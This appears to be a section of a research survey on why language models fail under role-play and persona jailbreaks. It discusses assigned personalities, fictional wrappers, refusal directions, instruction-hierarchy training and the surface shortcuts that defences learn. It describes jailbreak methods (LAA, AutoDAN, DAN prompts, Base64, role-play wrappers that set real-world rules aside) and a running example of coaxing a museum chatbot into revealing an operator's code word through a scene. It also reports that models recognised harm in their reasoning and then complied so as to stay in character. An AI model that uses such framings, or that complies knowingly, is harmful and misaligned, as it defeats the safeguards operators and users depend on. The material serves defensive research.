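Assigned characters and stories also shared what Danilov and colleagues call immersive simulation mode. One of the features behind it was active in 7.7% of the default samples, over 90% of the samples for each assigned character, and every user-requested story. When the researchers suppressed this feature and a related one, the model wrote like an assistant attempting a character, often with an introduction, instead of writing as the character. The mode sometimes appeared in the default setting too, mostly when users expressed strong emotions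 such as stress or anger. That fits the drift Lu and colleagues found in conversations resembling therapy.

These results suggest that an assigned persona works more like a layer over the Assistant than a substitute for it, which would explain how the capped Qwen could play a criminal and still withhold criminal help. They also suggest that the model processes a request for the guide to *be* a night guard differently from a request to *write* one. But the four characters were harmless, and the shared features concerned offers of help, reassurance and being an AI, so the study does not establish whether the tendency to refuse stays when the model is assigned a character or disappears when it writes one in a story.

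### How an assigned character affects other attacks

A personality that an operator gives a chatbot for ordinary reasons can also affect how well the model resists other kinds of attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this on seven older open-weight models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used system prompts to give each model one of five personalities, based on the Big Five traits from psychology. They then sent it 50 harmful requests, disguised by one of three automated jailbreak methods. They had prepared the attacks against the model with no assigned personality and reused them unchanged.

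No personality led to a harmful response without a jailbreak, but when a jailbreak was used, the personality sometimes greatly changed its success rate. The table gives success rates for two of the jailbreak methods. LAA uses the model's token probabilities to tune the attack, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate variations on jailbreaks written by people.

| Personality | Llama-2-7B, LAA | Llama-2-13B, LAA | Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN |
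|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% | 90% | 54% |
| Open | 14% | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% | 86% | 42% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% | 52% | 2% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% | 72% | 48% |

Park and colleagues conclude that a personality's effect on an attack's success depends on the combination of personality, model and attack. The conscientious personality raised the success of LAA against Llama-2-7B by 56 points but changed the results of the other two methods by no more than four, and it made no difference to LAA against Llama-2-13B.

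The wording of the personality also matters. For Llama-2-13B, the researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each description. On average, the five traits stayed in the same order of risk, but nearly all the averages were well above the original figures. The original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. An operator who chose that personality for its safety would have been relying on one particular phrasing.

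In the study, at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but the highest of five results will often exceed a single baseline by chance, and several of the increases amounted to one request out of 50. Chance doesn't explain the largest increase. On an expanded set of 520 requests, the conscientious personality raised LAA's success against Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 53.9%. But the same attack never succeeded against that model on two other collections of harmful requests, whatever its personality. The researchers scored those collections by searching for refusal phrases, but the same method gave 56% on the original requests, so the difference probably comes from the requests rather than the scoring.

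Ordinary job descriptions had effects just as large. Park and colleagues tested 15 from a public collection of prompts. Against Llama-2-13B, a philosophy tutor raised the success rate of LAA from 14% to 64%, and a performance engineer lowered it to 4%. Against Llama-2-7B, all 15 jobs raised it, to between 10% and 86%, and all five personalities raised it too. When every character weakens a model, the cause may be the long system prompt rather than the character. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would help separate the two.

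The researchers also trained a linear probe on hidden states from just before the model replied, to predict whether each attack would succeed. In Llama-2-13B, the personalities' average probe scores had a correlation of 0.94 with their attack success rates. This is not very surprising, because a probe that predicts individual successes well should also rank the averages well. The correlation fell to 0.61 in a harder test on the 15 job descriptions, which the probe had not been trained on. Park and colleagues present the probe as a predictor and do not claim that the direction it found causes the model to comply.

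### A change of character and a change of rank

In the 1,100 jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues scored, the persona was in the system prompt. A model that adopted it was obeying its operator, as the instruction hierarchy requires, and no user was contradicting a system message. The model instead broke a trained safety policy that operators cannot waive. The insider-trading persona did come from the user, but it also conflicted with trained limits rather than an operator's rule. These success rates therefore don't show how often a visitor's persona would defeat the museum's ban.

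The ban could be harder or easier to defeat. Because the code word is harmless, keeping the guide in its default character would protect the word only if that character includes following the operator's instructions. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

The two kinds of failure should look different. If an override command succeeds, the guide can still speak as a polite museum guide while following the wrong person's instruction. If a persona succeeds by changing the character, the model may still give the museum's instructions priority, but it is now predicting someone who would say the word. The way the guide speaks, describes itself and answers unrelated questions may also change. This change varies in degree, can fade after a few practical questions, and can happen without any instruction.

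The two failures should also show different signs. A check for conflicting instructions, like the one Kariyappa and Suh used, would find no conflict in a conversation that drifts because the user is upset. A monitor on the Assistant Axis might miss a guide that reveals the code word, in its usual helpful voice, to a visitor who told it to ignore the rule.

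## How a fictional scene weakens refusal of a request the model recognises as harmful

A harmful request inside a story still contains its dangerous subject matter, so the model has the information it needs to refuse. If it complies, the scene may have led it to classify the request as harmless, or the model may still recognise the harm without this causing a refusal. Experiments on open models mostly support the second explanation. They also show that a role-play prompt can succeed even when the persona itself contributes little.

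### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusal inside 13 open chat models. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, and kept the vector *r* that best controlled refusal. To remove its direction from a hidden state *h*, they used

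*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *r̂*⟩ *r̂*,

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. After this change, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding *r* had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

The models normally refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a vector that distinguishes the two could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful instructions that the models accepted and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. An accepted harmful instruction therefore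 resembled other harmful instructions at the first position and other accepted instructions a few tokens later.

Steering along either direction could make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to tell the two apart. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model usually answered "No" for harmless instructions. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

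The result for the harmfulness direction is the stronger of the two, because a general push towards refusal would produce the opposite of "Certainly". The "No" produced by the refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that was really refusing would not answer the question at all. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words that usually express refusal.

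Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. According to the forum version, a detector that read Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

Describing refusal as "a single direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a different direction for each. But steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones).

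### The same requests with and without role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined how role-play affects these signals. They took 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then put the requests, still plainly stated, into four role-play wrappers that presented them as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study.

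The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests, with the role-play figures averaged over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

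Refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. Gemma's low starting rates are doubtful because they come from a program that searched for typical refusal phrases and probably missed many refusals. A later part of the study used a language model to judge the replies to about half of the same requests, and by that measure Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain AdvBench requests.

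A second problem is that the other three models' plain prompts included a one-line system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and their role-play prompts didn't. Omitting a system message can greatly reduce refusal. After Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2-7B to remove its refusal direction, it complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, although that prompt contained explicit safety guidelines. But the omission can't explain most of the drop here. Gemma's prompt format has no system message, and its refusals fell too. When Chowdhury and colleagues later kept the system message the same with and without role-play, average refusal across three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

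Larger models may be somewhat more resistant. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 2.5% of harmful requests when they were made plainly and 34.2% under the security-exercise wrapper, where it refused 64.8%. The 8-billion-parameter version complied with 82.2% of a subset of the same requests under that wrapper. All of these models are old and far weaker than current frontier models.

### How much of the difference survives

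To see what the models registered, the researchers took the same kind of difference as Arditi and colleagues, this time between the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The result is a contrast, a vector showing how differently the model represents the two kinds of request. Call it **r** for plain requests and **δ** for requests inside a wrapper. The projection score measures how much of the original contrast remains:

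ρ = ⟨**δ**, **r**⟩ / (‖**r**‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny number (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and the plain contrast was **r** = (4, 0), so that ‖**r**‖² = 16. A wrapped contrast of (3.2, 1) gives (3.2 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.8, so 80% of the original contrast remains. A wrapped contrast of (0.4, 1) gives 1.6 / 16 = 0.1. The second coordinate doesn't affect either score because it is perpendicular to the original contrast.

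Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score over the words of the request and over the tokens of the role tag that opens the assistant's reply. They used AdvBench requests that a model refused when plain but not under role-play, and averaged the score over the last quarter of the layers. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the average was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the role tag. Qwen3 had similar scores, 0.76 and 0.07. The researchers call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". The relay is the proposed link that carries information about harm from the request to the decision to refuse.

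A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk, turned in another direction, or both. Both happened in Llama. At the start of the answer, the wrapped contrast was on average 29% as long as the plain one, and the cosine similarity between them was 0.47.

The gap between the two places looks larger than it should because each wrapper put its task instructions after the request. A model reads from left to right, so those instructions could not affect the hidden states of the request and could lower the score only where the answer begins.

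A fairer comparison uses the same position in the text and the same wrappers. When the three models kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30, clearly higher than when they stopped refusing. Some of these groups contained fewer than ten requests, but the gap remained when the researchers used only wrappers with at least 20 retained refusals and measured every group against a common reference. This result partly repeats Zhao and colleagues' finding that hidden states just before the reply reflect whether the model is about to refuse. It doesn't establish that a weaker contrast causes compliance.

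### Persona, scenario and instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into three elements and tested them separately. The persona is who should answer and in what capacity, the scenario is the situation in which the request is placed, and the instructions are the task, rules and form of the answer. In the museum's night-guard request, the persona would be the guard, the scenario would be locking up the galleries, and the instructions would be to write the exchange as a short scene.

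Each of three elements can be present or absent, which gives eight possible prompts. The researchers tested all eight with 457 harmful requests. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

| Elements around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
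| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The rows for persona and scenario and for scenario and instructions have almost identical refusal rates, but their harmful compliance differs by 15 points.

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The scenario raised compliance by only about 3 points when added to a plain request, so most of the scenario's effect depended on the instructions.

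The 12.4-point increase somewhat understates the persona's effect, because harmful compliance was already high without it. In the three-model figures, adding the persona last raised harmful compliance by 14.4 points, compared with 29.3 for the scenario and 29.7 for the instructions. Adding the persona to the scenario alone raised it by 31.2 points. The persona still had the smallest effect of the three in each of these matched comparisons.

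The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain, which also affects the persona figure most. If every uncertain or unclassified reply were given the label least favourable to the finding, the scenario and the instructions would still raise harmful compliance, but the persona might lower it.

These results are hard to explain by character alone. Without a persona, the scenario and instructions still produced harmful compliance about two-thirds of the time. If role-play worked only by moving the model away from the Assistant, removing the description of another character should have removed most of the effect. However, a scenario can imply a speaker without naming one, so the model may still have changed character to some extent, and nobody measured these prompts on the Assistant Axis to find out.

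The instructions may also have acted partly as an override command. In the security-exercise wrapper, they included a rule that set real-world rules aside. The researchers tested each element as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the 53.7 points came from rules like this and how much from asking for a detailed answer in a particular format. Few role-play jailbreaks are likely to rely on persona framing alone if even these carefully divided ones did not.

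### When the character matters more

The personas in the wrappers were analysts, officers and other professionals, the kind of character that Lu and colleagues found close to the Assistant. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of 80 fictional characters, taken from an existing collection that sorts them into four moral levels, from heroes to villains. They matched each character with five suitable harmful tasks, then tested each task alone, with the persona added, and rewritten as a scene for that character.

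| Character | Qwen3-32b, persona | Qwen3-32b, persona and scene | DeepSeek-v3.2, persona | DeepSeek-v3.2, persona and scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 40.0% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Flawed but good | 40.0% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 27.0% |
| Self-serving | 76.8% | 83.7% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Villains | 89.9% | 86.0% | 74.7% | 83.8% |

The tasks alone succeeded 57.9% of the time on Qwen3-32b and 46.1% on DeepSeek-v3.2. Compared with these baselines, good characters made both models safer and bad ones made them less safe. The biggest change was between flawed but good characters and self-serving ones, who don't need to be cruel to break a rule. For the bad characters, the scene changed the success rate by −4 to +9 points, much less than the persona did.

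Qin and colleagues swapped the heroes' and villains' tasks on Qwen3-32b to test whether the villains had succeeded more often only because their tasks were easier to get answered. The villains succeeded 59% of the time with either set, while the heroes succeeded 27% of the time with their own tasks and 18% with the villains'. The character made more difference than the task, although 59% is well below the villains' rate in the main test and the researchers do not explain why.

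Qin and colleagues found a large effect of persona and a small effect of scenario, nearly the reverse of what Chowdhury and colleagues found. The most likely reason is the choice of characters. A military analyst isn't especially inclined to help with a crime, so the surrounding text has to make the request seem appropriate. A villain's description already does that, much as the lenient grader's description already included high marks. The baselines also differed. Qin's tasks came from a collection of persuasive jailbreaks, so even the version without a persona was an attack.

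### Restoring refusal and what it costs

If the weakened contrast at the start of the answer helps cause compliance, restoring it should bring refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by taking harmful role-play prompts and, at the point where the answer begins, adding the missing part, **r** − **δ**, to the hidden states. In the two-dimensional example, the missing part is (4, 0) − (0.4, 1) = (3.6, −1), and adding it returns the contrast to (4, 0).

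With the best layer and strength, this edit made Llama refuse every request under all four wrappers. It worked less consistently on the other models. Qwen2.5 reached only about 71% refusal on AdvBench under the academic wrapper, and for Qwen3 the edit raised refusal by 99.2 points under the security-exercise wrapper but by 0.2 points under the military one. When the researchers removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, the model failed to refuse 96.8% of them in the most extreme case. They built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the figures show that hidden states at this point can control refusal, but not how well the edits would work on new requests.

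A stricter experiment targeted one element at a time and tested the edits on requests that had not been used to build them. The researchers took prompts containing both the scenario and the instructions, and shifted the model's hidden states towards the average for prompts without the scenario. On 258 AdvBench requests, harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. The researchers had already used at least 230 of these requests in earlier analyses of Llama, so the requests were not entirely new.

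The same edits raised refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Under the military wrapper, one edit raised Gemma's refusal of harmless requests from 1.6% to 100%. An edit like that makes the model refuse everything without restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Llama's results differed sharply between two neighbouring layers, which its average does not show. Editing layer 12 cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points, depending on the wrapper, and raised refusal of harmless requests by about one point. Editing layer 13 cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised refusal of harmless requests by about 66.

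A narrower intervention worked better. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those the heads had produced for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads that included none of these three did not have this effect. Using this method as a defence, however, would require knowing which part of the prompt is the scenario and running the model without it.

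It is also hard to tell whether the replacement preserved useful answers, because there were few to begin with. Before any edit, the judge rated only 14.3% of Llama's replies to the harmless requests in these prompts as useful and 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. It labelled 31.4% as harmful, even though the requests were harmless. The judge may have mislabelled some of these, but the wrapper may also have pulled harmless requests towards harmful content. If so, the contrast may be weaker because the harmless version looks more harmful, rather than because the harmful version looks more harmless.

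The researchers could not trace a full pathway from the request to the refusal. They suspected that the three heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it, but swapping the heads' outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed harmful compliance, by as much as 25 points. They also tested whether a layer 10 component that responds to the instructions works through particular heads at layer 12, but holding those heads at their original outputs did not change the component's effect. It is also unclear whether any of the successful replacements work by restoring the contrast that the projection score measures.

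The term "relay" therefore describes a pattern, and the connection it implies is still a hypothesis. The hypothesis has some practical appeal because it suggests training models so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal, as *HARC* (2026) attempts.

### Reasoning that notes the danger

Reasoning before answering barely helped Qwen3 refuse, although it gives a model another chance to notice the harm. Turning reasoning on changed Qwen3's rate of harmful compliance under role-play from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench and from 87.5% to 87.9% on HarmBench. Its projection score was already below 0.1 before it wrote any reasoning.

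The refusal signal can also weaken later. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier research on the hidden states of reasoning models. Many poorly aligned models correctly identified harmful prompts and kept a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning, but the signal dropped sharply just before the answer.

Qin and colleagues had a language model check the reasoning traces of four models playing villains, first for any recognition that the request was harmful and then for eight kinds of excuse. The list came from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify conduct that violates their own standards. The researchers used it to classify text and did not claim that models have human motives.

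| Model | Complied | Recognised the risk | Argued for staying in character | Argued that fiction does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8b | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% |

The models recognised the risk in 54% to 93% of cases. This range is slightly misleading as evidence of knowing compliance, because the model with the highest figure almost always refused. The other three models provide better evidence. Qwen3-32b complied in 86.0% of cases and recognised the risk in 66.0%, so it must have done both in at least 52%. The same calculation gives at least 47% for DeepSeek and 28% for Qwen3-8b.

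Qin and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the trace identified the harm and then justified complying. Qwen3-32b recognised the risk too rarely for this to have happened in more than about 77% of the successful jailbreaks against it, and the limits for the other two models are slightly lower. The 92% matches the average rate at which the three models argued for staying in character, whether or not they recognised the harm or complied.

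The excuse in these models' traces was usually that the character would comply and the model had to stay faithful to the character. In these cases, the story provided a competing reason to answer, and consistency with the role was treated as part of the task. The excuse was seldom that the request was harmless because it was fictional.

That reason did not always lead to compliance. Qwen3-8b's traces contained an argument for staying in character in 93.9% of cases, but the model complied in only 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of cases the argument appeared without compliance. The argument may accompany role-play in general more than it explains compliance. In a separate check, a judge that saw only the trace predicted with 93.5% accuracy whether the model would comply. The traces therefore contain information about the outcome, but this would also be true if they only recorded the model's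 decision.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, which answered without writing out its reasoning. It complied in 35.4% of cases when playing flawed but good characters and in 76.1% when playing self-serving ones.

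## What training teaches about commands and about characters

Models are trained to refuse harmful requests and to put an operator's instructions above a user's. The published training data for ranking instructions consist mainly of explicit conflicts between them, which look much more like override commands than stories. Personas are harder to train against because developers also want their models to play characters.

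### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives. A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One of their attacks gave GPT-4 rules against using the normal wording of refusals. GPT-4 answered 25% of 32 harmful requests under these rules, and none when the researchers inverted them.

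The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in Base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them.

Wei and colleagues were explaining jailbreaks, but both causes also apply to commands against an operator's rule.

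| | Override command | Persona framing |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Doing what the user just asked competes with keeping the operator's rule | Staying in character competes with refusing |
| Mismatched generalisation | The command is worded or delivered unlike the ones in training | Refusal learned on plain requests does not carry over to scenes |

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes the success of the "Do Anything Now" prompts to a conflict between safety training and the model's other training objectives. The prompts give detailed instructions for playing the character, which the model has learned to follow. They also ask for a reply that opens with the character's name, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

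The conflict is partly built into the training objective. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI maximised roughly

E[*r*] − β D(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[log π(pretraining text)],

where *r* is the reward for a good reply, π is the model in training, π₀ is an earlier version of it, and D measures how far apart the two are. The last two terms reward the model for continuing to write as it did before. Suppose π₀ would refuse a plain harmful request half the time, but would refuse the same request only once in a thousand times when a fictional criminal is speaking. A model that always refuses then pays a penalty of at least β ln 2, or about 0.7β, on the plain request and β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, on the fictional one. A large enough reward for refusing can outweigh both, but it has more to overcome when a character is speaking.

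In the experiments in the previous section, models often recognised the harm and complied anyway. This fits the first cause better than the simplest version of the second, in which the story keeps the model from recognising the harm. But a model might recognise harm in a scene without having learned to refuse there too, which would be a subtler kind of mismatched generalisation.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to confirm the second cause by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time. But a combination can also put more pressure on the model to comply, so its success would not show which cause was at work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that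 they had only "indirect confirmation" of their account, because they could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

### Teaching a model which instructions to ignore

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described the first method for training a model to follow the ranking. The method uses two kinds of examples, because a model that ignored every user instruction would be useless.

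"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training examples with compatible instructions. A language model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, which were then distributed between higher- and lower-ranking messages. The model being trained learned to give the same reply it would have given to the whole request, and so to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the rest.

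To create training examples of conflicting instructions, a language model wrote system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and user messages meant to trick the model being trained into breaking them. That model was trained to give the reply it would have given if it had never seen the user's instruction, or a reply that another model had checked against the rule. If ignoring the instruction left nothing to answer, as when a user only announces that the chatbot is now DAN, it was trained to refuse.

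Translation and similar tasks needed only examples of conflicting commands, because the model should translate everything in the user's message, including any commands. For web pages, the researchers trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the target model. The correct answer was the one the target model would have given without the planted instructions.

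Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reproduce the target replies, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. They compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness was up to 63% higher, with some of the largest gains against system prompt extraction. It was up to 34% higher against types of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The model trained on hierarchy examples also refused harmless requests more often on two tests, one of ordinary questions about the system message and one of permitted requests that resembled jailbreaks.

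In one example, the operator had told the model to be a talkative monkey interested only in sport climbing. A user then told it that it had been upgraded to guard an important system and should now grant access. The model without hierarchy training granted access, while the model with the training replied that it just wanted to talk about climbing. The training had taught the model to keep the operator's character when a user tried to replace that character, which is different from learning to distrust characters in general.

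### Rewards that a program can check

OpenAI's later method relies on reinforcement learning throughout. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define correct behaviour by narrowing down a set of acceptable replies. Let *B*₀ contain every possible reply, and let *C*ᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the *i*-th source, counting down from the highest rank. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

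The museum bans every reply that contains the code word. A visitor's demand for the word allows only replies that contain it, so no reply can satisfy both, and the demand has no effect. The night-guard request also has no effect if the scene and the word count as one constraint. If they count as separate constraints, the guide can still write the scene and leave the word out.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the problems that shaped the training tasks. A model may break a rule because the rule is complicated, judges make mistakes, and refusing everything can earn a high reward. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only in JSON, and had a short Python program grade each reply.

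During training, an attacking model with no safety training received the rule and wrote a lower-ranking message to break it, then revised the message after testing it on the current version of the model being trained. That model then answered the final message several times and earned reward for the replies that kept the rule. In some tasks, the attacker instead reworded a harmless request to sound forbidden, and a refusal counted as failure. In the museum, for example, a visitor might ask for an invented code word to use in a game at home.

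Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, and the share of comparisons it won against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat replies fell from 71% to 66%.

The tasks with harmless requests were essential. Without them, robustness was a little higher, at 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

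The training also helped with harmful requests, even though the training data had not included any. When the system prompt contained a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the written policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between the system and the user, which the model has learned to resolve. Hierarchy training might therefore help against personas too, but they did not report separate results for personas.

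### Whether the data contain stories

Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, noting that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. The data did include changes of character, but as conflicts that the user states openly, such as telling a car dealer's chatbot that it is now a gardening helper. A request for a scene in which a car salesman gives away a car for a dollar would be a different sort of example, because the user doesn't openly state a conflict.

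Guo and colleagues also excluded jailbreaks, because a program can't reliably grade them. But their attacking model could word its messages in any way, and they encouraged it to try different strategies. One attack in their appendix is written as a simulated conversation in which the assistant has agreed to stop using JSON. The night-guard scene would suit this method, since a program can search a story for a code word. The published tasks leave a blank where the attack goes, and the researchers do not report how many attacks used a character or a story.

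Newer training sets also focus on explicit conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the preferred and rejected replies. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. More levels help a model decide whose instruction takes priority, but they don't help it find a conflict that the user hasn't stated.

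These facts describe published research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made public which examples went into their current models, or in what proportions, so we can only infer that those models have seen many commands and few stories. That inference could easily be wrong for a particular model. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had already trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play in 2023.

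Models may also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. He and colleagues argue that most modern data consist of conversations with role tags, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system message asks. A model trained on them would learn to trust system text even without any examples of conflict. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

### Learning the wording instead of the source

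A model can do well on hierarchy tests without learning to tell sources apart. Ye and colleagues distinguish perceiving who wrote a text from memorising what attacks look like. A museum-guide chatbot that perceives the source ignores any command on a web page, whereas one that has memorised attacks ignores only the commands it recognises and may follow a new kind.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether a trained model tracks the source of a command. They trained a GPT-3.5 model on data built to Wallace and colleagues' recipe, then gave it system prompts with rules about what to refuse. An override command appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Operators can waive their own rules, so a model that tracks the source should refuse less often when the command is in the system prompt. The trained model refused 99.8% of the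 time when the command came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%.

The training therefore made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, at least on these 50 prompts. If the museum ended its treasure hunt and added a line telling the guide to disregard the ban, a guide trained this way would probably still keep the secret.

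Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it had no attacks to memorise. In each example, the user's text could be read as an instruction, but the correct response treated it as material for the system's task. The model became better at resisting attacks, but it had learned two shortcuts.

The first was to go by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed, so it was recognising familiar tasks rather than using the tags. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its success rate against one set of extraction attacks from 33% to 96%.

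The second was to treat whatever came first as the system's instruction. On a simple password task, the retrained model resisted every attack until the researchers put general advice, such as a reminder to be truthful, ahead of the operator's main rule. Its accuracy then fell below 50%. The same thing happened when they changed only the numbers that mark each token's position.

They turned this weakness into a partial remedy by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the two messages. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1, where *d* is 256 or 512. With the original training data, this raised Llama's success against the extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but against hijacking attacks only from 33% to 37%.

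Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts learned by models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods meant to stop prompt injection. They note that the training data for such defences consist largely of explicit attacks, including override commands, which often come late in a prompt. They gave the defended models two harmless exam questions in a row. On one general knowledge test, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 4% of the second without StruQ.

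Li and colleagues have weaker evidence that models react to individual words. They report that adding a word typical of attacks raises false refusals by 40 to 50 points, but increases that large occurred only in two separate filters that screen prompts, not in the retrained models. On 113 harmless prompts containing such words, the retrained models' refusal rates ranged from 2.7 points below the original models' to 12.4 points above. Even for the filters, the words explain only part of the increase, since removing them lowered one filter's refusals by 30 points and the other's by 11.

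Neither study tested personas. But a defence that reacts to the wording or position of an override command may not react to the night guard scene, which contains neither the usual override wording nor a second task.

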